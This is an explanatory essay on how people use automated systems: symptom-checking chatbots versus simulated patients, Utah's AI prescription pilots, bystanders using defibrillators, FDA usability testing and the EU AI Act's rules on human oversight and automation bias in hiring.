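They also have a more basic limitation. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and asks for one choice from a short list. It tests what the model knows, but not whether a patient would have supplied those facts or acted on the answer. The trial's averages can be written as a product of three rates:

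0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34.

The first number is the models' success rate with the full text. The second is the share of that success that remained in conversation, and the third is the largest share of the relevant suggestions that users can have kept in their final answers. Perfect medical knowledge would raise the first number to 1 but the result to only 36%. If users had instead kept three quarters of the relevant suggestions, the result would have been about 51%. This calculation is simplified, because some users already knew the answer and a better model might also give better explanations. Still, more knowledge of these common conditions would have helped little.

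### Why simulated patients did not predict them either

A conversation with a simulated patient looks like a better test because the chatbot has to get the facts from the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and let it consult the same three chatbots. They ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

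The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real users. They also poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find difficult. When simulated GPT-4o users did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, real users did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated and real users' scores showed no relationship.

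Simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. If each had had an even chance of success, ten identical results would have occurred in about one in 500 combinations. Real patients differ in what they notice, what they leave out and whom they trust, but the ten simulated patients in each combination were more like repeated runs of the same patient.

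Their better scores probably have a similar explanation. Telling a language model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. GPT-4o may well have passed on the word "suddenly" because it had learned that doctors care about it, and used the same medical knowledge to pick the more plausible suggestion.

If these simulated patients never make the omission that causes the failure, a developer could run a million conversations without finding the problem. Testing a product only on the staff who built it has the same flaw, but software makes it easy to collect a large and misleading sample.

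One remedy is to vary the simulated patients more. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* used 60 invented people who differed in age, health literacy, anxiety, trust in medicine and access to a doctor, with 30 sets of symptoms in Japanese. According to its full title, the model persistently underestimated the urgency of cases with danger signs, even after the researchers made its answers more reproducible. This matters for the headache example because a chatbot that gives everyone the same advice can be consistently wrong. But the audit involved no real patients, so it cannot show whether an invented person with low health literacy writes like a real one.

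Simulations are still worth running as a first check. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient who describes everything clearly, it will probably do so to real people too, and the developer can fix that without putting anyone at risk. Passing the check is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot will perform with real people. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so developers could build simulated patients that omit symptoms about as often as the participants did. They would then need to test the simulations' predictions against results from a new group of people before relying on them.

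### Whether the results still apply

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and they may also ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on performance, though they doubt that higher exam scores will necessarily help real users.

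The invented scenarios could have biased the results in either direction. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without having to find it in a paragraph, and would probably mention it. On the other hand, participants started from a clear written description and were not frightened or in pain. They also received just £2.25 each, so some may have put in less effort than they would for their own health. That would affect the control group too, but impatience may do more harm in a long chatbot conversation than in a quick search. The scenarios covered common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones that are hard to find with a search engine.

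The comparison is also dated. In 2024, few participants saw AI-written summaries in their search results. A control group searching the web today might see them often, so researchers would need to retest the trial's finding that ordinary searching works better.

Research published since then does not settle whether the gap has closed. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, identified ten studies of symptom assessment and managing one's own care. Most of the evidence came from what people said about chatbots or from checks on the chatbots' answers, some of which found inappropriate guidance in emergencies. Such studies can show that people like a chatbot or that its answers are sound, but Bean's chatbots would have done well on both measures.

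*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models still aren't safe for making unsupervised clinical decisions because they deal poorly with what patients leave out. The argument fits the transcripts well. But one of the two main findings the paper starts from comes from Bean's trial, so the paper should not count as separate evidence about newer models.

Larger and more realistic studies are appearing. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a free website where visitors could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The visitors were seeking help for themselves, which avoids the problem of using paid volunteers. But because they chose the format, those who preferred to chat may have differed from the rest. The records also show what visitors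 intended to do next, but not whether that was the right choice. Repeating Bean's trial with current models, again comparing real users with a control group, would provide the most convincing evidence.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. A chatbot can do the same. Answering "Did it come on suddenly?" is much easier than realizing that the speed of onset is worth mentioning.

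*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested this idea with prototypes of a health chatbot. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. All ten answered its questions rather than losing patience and leaving, although ten willing volunteers are weak evidence about the general public. Participants also wanted to know how to manage their conditions, and the researchers went on to test versions that combined immediate answers with questions.

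People may prefer a chatbot without making better decisions with it. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much good questions could help. If such questions had restored the chatbots' success in conversation to the 95% that the models reached with the full text, but users had still kept only half of the relevant suggestions, about 48% of final answers would have named a relevant condition. That is roughly the same as in the control group. To do better than an ordinary search, the chatbot would also have to help users choose among its suggestions, perhaps by giving one recommendation and explaining which new symptom would change it.

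### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a much narrower use of AI, a start-up called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026 in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a visit to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says that the AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. The pilot covers creams and other treatments applied to the skin, but not pills, and it excludes severe acne.

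Patients pay $4.99 to subscribe, answer basic health questions and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. They check in weekly, and the company passes those who are not improving to a clinician. These patients have far less to work out than someone using a general chatbot.

| Patient's task | General chatbot | Utah acne pilot |
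|---|---|---|
| Give the relevant information | Decide what to mention | Answer set questions and take photographs |
| Choose among suggestions | Compare several illnesses | Receive a treatment from an approved list |
| Judge the urgency | Choose between home, a doctor and hospital | Recognize that the problem is probably acne |
| Notice that the advice has failed | Decide when to seek more help | Report progress each week |

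The patient still has to answer accurately. For example, doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoid creams, a common acne treatment, during pregnancy. If the approved list includes one, the form must include a question about pregnancy, and the patient must know the answer. But answering a question is much easier than thinking to mention a pregnancy unprompted. A poor choice of cream is also less likely to cause serious harm than advice to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage. The weekly check-ins also give the patient several chances to report a problem.

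Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For about 500 more, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards in daily batches. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. This would be better evidence if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since a suggestion can sway even professionals who read scans.

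These numbers are large enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If the first 100 patients all do well, a problem could still affect up to 3% of patients, at 95% confidence. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 45% chance of appearing among the first 600. Weekly samples will miss most isolated mistakes, but they can catch repeated ones. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Relying on samples would be reckless for chest pain, but it is reasonable for mild acne, where late correction usually does little harm.

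Utah's earlier pilot shows that a narrow task can still be risky. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the patient has even less to describe than someone with acne. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven renewals per 100 requests, and some of these drugs can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed.

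Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board urged officials in April to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before review could be loosened. Loosening review based on results is better than loosening it after a certain number of patients, provided that someone other than the company judges the results. The state has begun an independent review.

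The acne agreement also gives the company a reason to be careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output, so a patient who clicks "accept" without reading them keeps the right to sue. It is less clear whether federal law allows the pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

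Narrowing the task doesn't solve the problem that Bean and colleagues studied, because their participants did not know what was wrong. Someone who opens an acne app has already decided that the problem is acne. A health service with a hundred narrow apps would still need a way to direct people to the right one, and a general chatbot used for this would face the same difficulties. The chatbot could direct people more safely by asking fixed questions about danger signs first and sending doubtful cases to a person. For some emergencies, a machine can make the entire diagnosis, as a defibrillator does when it determines for a lay user whether a shock is needed.

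Nolla is also considering birth control. The list of drugs could be just as short as the one for acne, but the patient's answers would matter more. The combined pill carries a higher risk of stroke for people who have migraine with aura (visual or other disturbances that usually come before the headache). Many patients don't know the term, so the app would need to describe the flashing lights or blind spots and ask whether they had ever had them, rather than ask "Do you have migraine with aura?"

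## Bystanders using automated defibrillators

Airports, schools and shopping centres keep automated external defibrillators (AEDs) for whoever is nearby when someone's heart stops. The manufacturer can't select or train that person, who may be twelve years old or speak little of the local language, and who will probably use the device only once. Even so, many people with no training can deliver a shock in under two minutes, largely because the device determines whether a shock is needed, which is the one decision that requires medical knowledge.

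### What the device decides

Many sudden cardiac arrests involve ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm, but survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute of delay, according to *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2020). Telling whether a shock would help also requires reading the heart's electrical rhythm, which a layperson cannot do.

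An AED reads the patient's heart rhythm through two adhesive pads on the chest. A semi-automated model then prompts the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automated one delivers the shock itself, according to *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices.

| Task | Who does it | What a mistake can cause |
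|---|---|---|
| Recognize a cardiac arrest | Bystander | Nobody fetches the AED |
| Switch the AED on | Bystander, though some models start when opened | No instructions and no shock |
| Place the pads | Bystander | No reading, or too little current through the heart |
| Decide whether to allow a shock | AED | A needless shock, or none when the patient needs one |
| Keep people clear | Bystander | A shock to someone touching the patient |
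| Deliver the shock | Bystander or AED, depending on the model | A late shock or none |

The shock button lets the bystander hold back a shock while somebody is touching the patient, but it does not let them give one the device has not allowed. The bystander still has to judge whether to use the AED. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for AEDs sold without a prescription describes a person in cardiac arrest as unresponsive and not breathing normally. Most people can check for those signs, although a frightened person may be unsure of the result.

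### Sixth-graders and professionals

In 1999 Gundry and colleagues compared sixth-graders with trained professionals in a simulated cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) reports that all the children put the pads in the right area.

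CBS News' *User-Friendly Defibrillators* (1999) reported that the 15 children received brief instructions on removing the pads and where to place them, although researchers usually describe the children as untrained. In later experiments, placing the pads was the step adults most often got wrong.

Still, a 23-second delay would reduce survival by only about 3 or 4%, whereas waiting five more minutes for an ambulance could reduce it by a third or more. Even a slow bystander with an AED is therefore much more useful than a paramedic who is still on the way.

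### Four devices, four results

In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) found that success depended heavily on the device. They asked 64 adults aged 35 to 55, none of them familiar with AEDs, to rush into a room and treat a clothed manikin. Sixteen participants used each of the four models. Some totals in the table are smaller, partly because the manikin could not register every pad position.

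| Device | Pads on bare skin | Pads too close together | Delivered a shock | Median time to shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 16 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 99 s |
| Zoll | 8 of 16 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 16 | 210 s |
| Cardiac Science | 9 of 16 | 0 of 13 | 12 of 16 | 132 s |
| Medtronic | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 93 s |

The Medtronic device was the fastest, but more than half of its users put the pads side by side, at the same height or on the same side of the chest, where much of the current might miss the heart. Andre and colleagues wonder whether people were copying television dramas. Of the 16 Philips users, 15 put both pads on bare skin and well apart, but only 7 of the 16 Medtronic users did. Measuring speed alone would have favoured the wrong design, as it would with drivers who grab the wheel before they understand the road.

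Many users of the other two devices had trouble much earlier. Five never opened the packet of pads, six left a protective liner on at least one pad, and five stuck the pads onto the manikin's clothes. Three Cardiac Science users delivered a shock with a liner still on, because small holes in it let part of the pad touch the skin. The researchers counted these as successful shocks, although they thought a real patient would probably have received too little energy.

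Andre and colleagues traced nearly all the problems to five design faults: a manual power switch, sparse instructions, parts that came loose, a picture showing only one pad, and a lack of explicit guidance on placing the pads. The Philips device showed both pad positions on each pad and used sensors to match its spoken instructions to the user's actions. Detecting what a user has just done is much easier than guessing how much they know, which adaptive office software tries to do.

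Philips paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, so independent evidence would be useful. Beckers and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Eames and colleagues, in which 24 people each tried three devices and misplaced about 4% of pads with a Philips device, 21% with the Medtronic and 42% with the Zoll. These models are more than twenty years old, so the ranking is a poor guide for buyers today. But it is good evidence that devices with the same medical function can differ greatly in how many people can use them.

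### Lectures, phone calls and longer prompts

Beckers and colleagues tested 236 first-year medical students in Germany. Without any instruction, 226 of them delivered a shock, taking 81 seconds on average, and 86% placed the pads correctly. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the average was 57 seconds and 93% placed the pads correctly. The students were a favourable sample, since they were young and interested in medicine, and 28 had already trained as nurses, paramedics or emergency technicians. Some of the improvement probably came from having done the test before, but no group repeated it without the lecture, so the size of that effect is unknown.

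Half of the students used a fully automatic device, which has no shock button. They were about 8 seconds slower in the first test, although the device should have been easier to use, and a programmed delay explains only 3 of those seconds. In the second test, three of them tried to press a shock button anyway and switched the device off. Removing a step helps only if users know it has been removed. Beckers and colleagues conclude that after the lecture everyone could deliver a shock within a minute, but their results include these three failures and times of up to 95 seconds.

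A bystander could also get help from someone on the phone. In Bang and colleagues' simulation, 90 South Korean students of tourism and police administration used an AED alone, guided by voice call, or guided by video call.

| | Alone | Voice call | Video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to switch on | 33 s | 18 s | 15 s |
| Average time from switching on to attaching pads | 25 s | 52 s | 64 s |
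| Average total time to shock | 84 s | 94 s | 107 s |
| Average score for attaching pads, out of 2 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.97 |

Voice guidance added about 10 seconds without improving pad placement. Some participants confused the manikin's left and right, a mistake that a guide who cannot see the pads cannot notice. Video guidance added about 23 seconds, but nearly everyone placed the pads correctly. The delay is probably worthwhile if it makes an otherwise useless shock effective.

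Across all three groups, 24% of participants misplaced the pads, 28% left the covers on, and 94% did not check that other people were clear before the shock. The last figure probably exaggerates the danger, because it counts missed checks, not people who would have received a shock. Andre and colleagues looked for actual contact with the manikin and found three cases, none likely to cause serious harm. But in a real emergency, relatives may be touching the patient, so a missed check could matter more.

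More detailed spoken instructions also take time. Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues (2022) analysed 70 trials in which Austrian students used one of four AEDs (*Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*). Chest compressions, which keep some blood moving until the heart restarts, began 115 seconds late on average. The spoken instructions up to the second rhythm check lasted 39 to 71 seconds, depending on the device. European guidelines recommend pausing compressions for less than 10 seconds around a shock, and no device achieved that.

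Inexperienced rescuers tend to want fuller instructions, so shortening them could leave some people unsure what to do. It would be better to reduce the need to pause compressions. Schäfer and colleagues describe research on neural networks that can analyse the heart rhythm during compressions, which would save time without requiring more of the bystander.

### How the FDA wants manufacturers to test

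The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends ways for manufacturers to test whether people can use a device safely. The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to update its terminology. The FDA's expectations for testing did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

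The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. It then divides users into groups whose tasks differ or whose characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. The FDA treats laypeople and health professionals as separate groups, and does the same for adults and children. Each group needs at least 15 participants, and the manufacturer's employees should not normally take part.

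Test participants should receive about the same training as real users. If most real users will have little or no training, participants should have none. The FDA says that people testing an AED sold over the counter should get only one attempt, because practice would be irrelevant in a real emergency. It also accepts time as a measure of success for AEDs, though it discourages this measure for most other devices.

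After the test, the manufacturer interviews participants about every use error and looks for the cause in the design. The test has no pass mark, so if 14 of 15 people succeed and the other makes a serious error, the manufacturer still has to explain that error. It cannot simply promise more training or a fix in the next version. To leave the error uncorrected, it must show that reducing the risk further is impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh that risk.

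This is a sensible use of a small test. Fifteen people are too few to measure precisely how often users leave a liner on a pad, but watching one person do it may reveal why. The detection formula gives the chance of seeing each of these errors from Bang and colleagues' simulation at least once among 15 participants.

| Problem | Share of participants | Chance that 15 people reveal it |
|---|---|---|
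| Left the pad covers on | 28% | 99% |
| Left the pad cable unconnected | 12% | 86% |
| Did not switch the device on first | 6% | 58% |
| Could not hear the dispatcher because of noise | 1% | 15% |

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants on a study by Faulkner of 60 people using software. Samples of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems, while the worst sample of five found only 55%. But the FDA cautions that people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem. If one adult in twenty cannot hear the spoken instructions, 15 participants chosen at random have a 46% chance of including no such person. A manufacturer should therefore deliberately recruit people with hearing loss. Andre and colleagues excluded anyone with uncorrected hearing loss, so their study could not show whether even the best device works for these users.

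Manufacturers don't always have to send the FDA a new test. In a July 2026 town hall on the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff gave software that detects lesions in the digestive tract as one example. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, users, training or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a brief summary.

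That would be reasonable for an AED with a better rhythm algorithm, because the bystander doesn't have to judge the algorithm's decision. It is less reassuring for lesion detection, where a doctor has to decide whether to trust each result. A new algorithm may make different mistakes, and the radiology experiments showed that wrong suggestions can mislead people badly. The doctor's task could become harder even if the screen looked the same. Staff said that the submission categories do not lower the standard for testing, so a careful manufacturer would still test how doctors handle the new algorithm's mistakes.

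### Why so many people can use an AED

A bystander using an AED has one patient, one goal and a fixed order of steps. The AED measures the heart rhythm directly, so the bystander doesn't have to work out what to tell it, as a person asking a chatbot about symptoms does.

The decision to shock is also easy to test separately from the user. A manufacturer can run the algorithm on a large collection of recorded heart rhythms for which specialists have agreed on the right answer. It can then test the instructions and pads on people, without expecting them to catch the algorithm's errors. The pads matter because even a perfect algorithm can't help the patient if the user can't open the packet. Under the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015), approval covers the pads, batteries and hardware keys for child use as well as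 the AED.

Most mistakes a bystander makes with an AED can be corrected. Someone who sticks a pad on a shirt can move it, and if the patient has only fainted, the device should advise no shock. A patient in ventricular fibrillation will probably die without a shock, so a clumsy attempt is usually much better than none. The main mistake that can't be corrected is losing time, especially by stopping chest compressions while struggling with the device.

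An AED is quite tolerant of wrong actions, but it has no fallback if the bystander does nothing, because it cannot attach its own pads. An automated car, by contrast, can slow down when its driver fails to respond.

### Children, noise and language

An AED is harder to use on a small child because the bystander has to change the settings. By default, AEDs give an adult-strength shock, and children under eight should receive less energy. In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of selecting the lower setting. The 90 participants were mostly Danish teachers and student teachers, and the researchers told them in advance to use the child mode.

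With a button marked for children, 64% of people managed to set the defibrillator for a child. With a special key, 7% did, and with the device that required different pads, nobody did. The key was visible on the front of the device, but no spoken or pictured instruction explained it. Hansen and colleagues suggest a short prompt, such as "child under 8 years, push the blue button". This would be an easy improvement to make, and people would no longer have to know that the child mode exists.

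The manikin was only slightly larger than a typical one-year-old, so participants should have put one pad on its chest and the other on its back. Most put both on the front, as the pictures on the devices showed for adults, and the pads overlapped in 86% of the cases the researchers could assess. Overlap was most common with the device that had the child button, because its pads were larger, a problem that testing the button alone would not have revealed.

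One participant refused to use the AED because the manikin resembled a child. This was probably the most dangerous response, because even an adult-strength shock is likely to be better than none for a child in ventricular fibrillation. Hansen and colleagues also cite a study that linked bystanders' use of AEDs on children to worse survival. The reason is unknown, and the children who received shocks may have differed from the others, but the result is worrying enough to justify more research.

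Noise makes instructions harder to absorb. McGaffick, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in a crisis moment*, gave 157 American students six short memory questions with sounds and pictures. Students surrounded by loud music, popping balloons and mock lightsaber fights answered 4.1 correctly on average, compared with 4.9 for those asked to answer somewhere quiet. The experiment did not involve an AED, and a real collapse would surely be more distracting than the conditions tested.

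Language was the main source of the other problems Beckers and colleagues recorded, though they give few details. Andre and colleagues excluded people with poor English. The FDA wants participants to live in the United States, partly because language affects how people understand instructions, but a manufacturer could meet that condition with 15 fluent English speakers. Good pictures help people who can't understand or hear the voice, and the child experiment shows why those pictures have to match the patient.

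### Whether anyone fetches the device

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants that the patient needed help and gave them an AED or put one nearby, so participants did not face the decision that is hardest for many bystanders. In a real emergency, someone has to recognize the cardiac arrest, find a device and be willing to use it on a person who may be dying.

Andre and colleagues cite a two-year study at Chicago's airports in which most of the patients who survived were saved by people with no duty to act and no previous AED training. Airports are unusually favourable places, though, because many people are around to notice a collapse. In South Korea, fewer than 5% of patients whose hearts stop outside hospital receive a shock before paramedics arrive, according to Bang and colleagues. They say people often don't know where to find an AED or how to use it, and fear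 hurting the patient. Some of the others would not have needed a shock, so the figure does not measure hesitation alone.

Bringing AEDs to more patients could help more people than improving the interface. Suppose that 1,000 patients need a shock, bystanders bring an AED to 50 of them, and 80% of those bystanders use it correctly. Forty patients then receive an effective shock. A perfect interface would help another 10, but bringing the existing AED to twice as many patients would help another 40.

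Emergency dispatchers may help. Schäfer and colleagues note that dispatchers can look up the nearest AED in regularly updated registers. Dispatchers could also tell a nervous caller that the device checks the heart before allowing a shock. In Bang and colleagues' simulation, people guided by voice call switched the device on sooner. Someone who is afraid to start might benefit even more from a call.

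## What EU law requires of the people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require many employers to choose and train the people who check their AI. Its most detailed rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

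### Provider and deployer

The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definitions. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for purposes that aren't private. An employer that builds and uses its own hiring tool is both provider and deployer.

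Many of the users in the earlier cases fall outside this arrangement. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain is not a deployer and has no employer to train them. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover a missile crew. Aircraft and cars stay mostly under their own safety laws, and an ordinary coding assistant is not usually high-risk. The high-risk rules probably affect radiologists the most.

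The European Commission publishes the AI Act online article by article. The provisions that matter most for users' abilities are Article 4 on AI literacy, Article 9 on risk management, Article 13 on instructions, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on deployers. An invented example shows how they fit together. A software company sells a tool that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. A retail chain buys it for 40 people: 30 full-time recruiters and 10 store managers who hire a few people a year.

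### What the provider has to assume, test and write down

Under Article 9, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use, which amounts to a short description of the target audience. The provider could not assume that users would be professional recruiters, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its sales materials. If the provider advertises the tool as one any manager can use, untrained managers are part of the intended use.

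The provider must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy store manager may well interview the top five applicants without opening the other applications, even if the manual advises against it.

Article 9 requires the provider first to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks that remain, and also to supply information and, where appropriate, training. If store managers misread the score and a clearer score would solve the problem, a warning in the manual is not enough. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so if a manager has only ten minutes for 300 applications, it is mostly up to the employer to fix that.

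The provider must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. A tool that rewards long, unbroken employment would give a low score to a 17-year-old applying for a Saturday job, and to someone who stopped work to look after a parent. These applicants never see the tool, so they depend on the recruiter to notice the problem.

Before selling the tool, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The tests must show that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including effective human oversight. A serious test would therefore give the tool to real recruiters and plant mistakes in the ranking. Suppose the provider requires users to correct 70% of the mistakes. If the recruiters correct 85% and the store managers 45%, the average for the chain's 40 users is 75%. The tool passes, although store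 managers fail to correct more than half of the mistakes.

Article 9 does not require each user group to pass separately, and it sets no number of participants, whereas the FDA recommends at least 15 from each group for medical devices. The provider also chooses its own threshold. Under these rules, a test could be excellent or very weak, depending on how careful the provider is.

Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate, how to interpret its output and how people should oversee it. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. For the ranking tool, the instructions might explain that scores are less reliable for applicants with foreign qualifications, and that a score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of doing the job well.

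However, the instructions only have to be comprehensible to the deployer, which is the retail chain. The head of personnel may understand them while the store managers never open them. A short warning next to the score would reach far more store managers.

### What the recruiter has to be able to do

Article 14 lists what the design must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to the ranking tool. The second and third columns give examples of what would help, which the Act does not require.

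| Ability in Article 14 | What the provider could build | What the employer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | A warning beside scores based on foreign qualifications | Practice with applications that the tool has misjudged |
| Remain aware of automation bias | An option to hide the ranking until the recruiter has formed a view | Planted mistakes, with feedback afterwards |
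| Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for each score | Worked examples for the chain's own jobs |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to reorder applicants without writing a long justification | A promise not to penalize disagreement |
| Intervene or stop the system | A button that restores the unranked list | Permission to press it without asking a manager |

A ranking is awkward to oversee because the recruiter mostly sees the top-ranked applicants. If the tool shortlists 20 of 300 applicants, a recruiter who reads those 20 applications can spot a weak candidate, but not a strong one in 150th place. If 14 of the other 280 applicants deserve an interview, a recruiter who also reads 20 of those 280 applications at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 14. The provider could add a few random applicants to every shortlist, so that recruiters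 check some of the low scores without having to remember to.

### What the employer has to supply

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The employer must also follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system.

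For the store managers, time is probably the scarcest kind of support. At two minutes each, reading 300 applications takes ten hours, while reading the shortlist and 20 others takes 80 minutes. If the chain allows 15 minutes per vacancy, even a well-trained manager with full authority can't do the job. But Article 26 sets no minimum time and leaves the employer free to organize its own resources.

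IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the skill or time to use it. Better evidence would be how long managers spend on each vacancy and how many mistakes they catch when some are planted to test them.

### Whether overseers correct biased advice

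Wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, and experiments on hiring give little reason to expect recruiters to do better. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI's help. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time.

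Some participants followed biased recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant. This is a problem for Article 14, which requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. A recruiter could understand automation bias, distrust the tool and still pick the candidates it recommends.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. If that holds in real offices, making the tool fair will protect applicants much better than asking a recruiter to notice that it is unfair.

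Research on public decisions is a little more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, 904 people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. In the third, 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern.

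The third experiment took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, although a training video would probably have less effect than a national scandal. The civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

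A recruiter often can't see bias in a single decision. When two candidates are equally good, it is reasonable to follow the tool's preference. Suppose that in such choices between a man and a woman, the tool favours the man 60% of the time, when a fair tool would do so half the time. A recruiter who follows it in 20 of these decisions will typically pick about 12 men, but a fair tool would also lead to at least 12 about a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the recruiter would pick about 600 men, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

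The employer or the provider is therefore much better placed than the recruiter to find this kind of bias, as long as someone analyses the logs. The recruiter can more easily catch individual mistakes, such as a score that ignores a relevant diploma.

### No measure of competence

Critics often object that the Act never defines the "necessary" competence, so an employer cannot look up how many planted mistakes a recruiter should catch or how much training is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticize the division of duties. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias depends heavily on the design and on working conditions, which the employer partly controls. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness.

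The usual reply is that one law covering hiring, border control and medical devices cannot set a single pass mark for all of them, and that technical standards can supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Standards organizations write them at the Commission's request, and providers can use them to show that they comply.

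The detail on human oversight was still missing in late 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI reached the EU's Official Journal in October, but it covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the two main European standards bodies, went out for comment in May. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed in August, and comments in Germany closed on 7 October. A draft of international guidance, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

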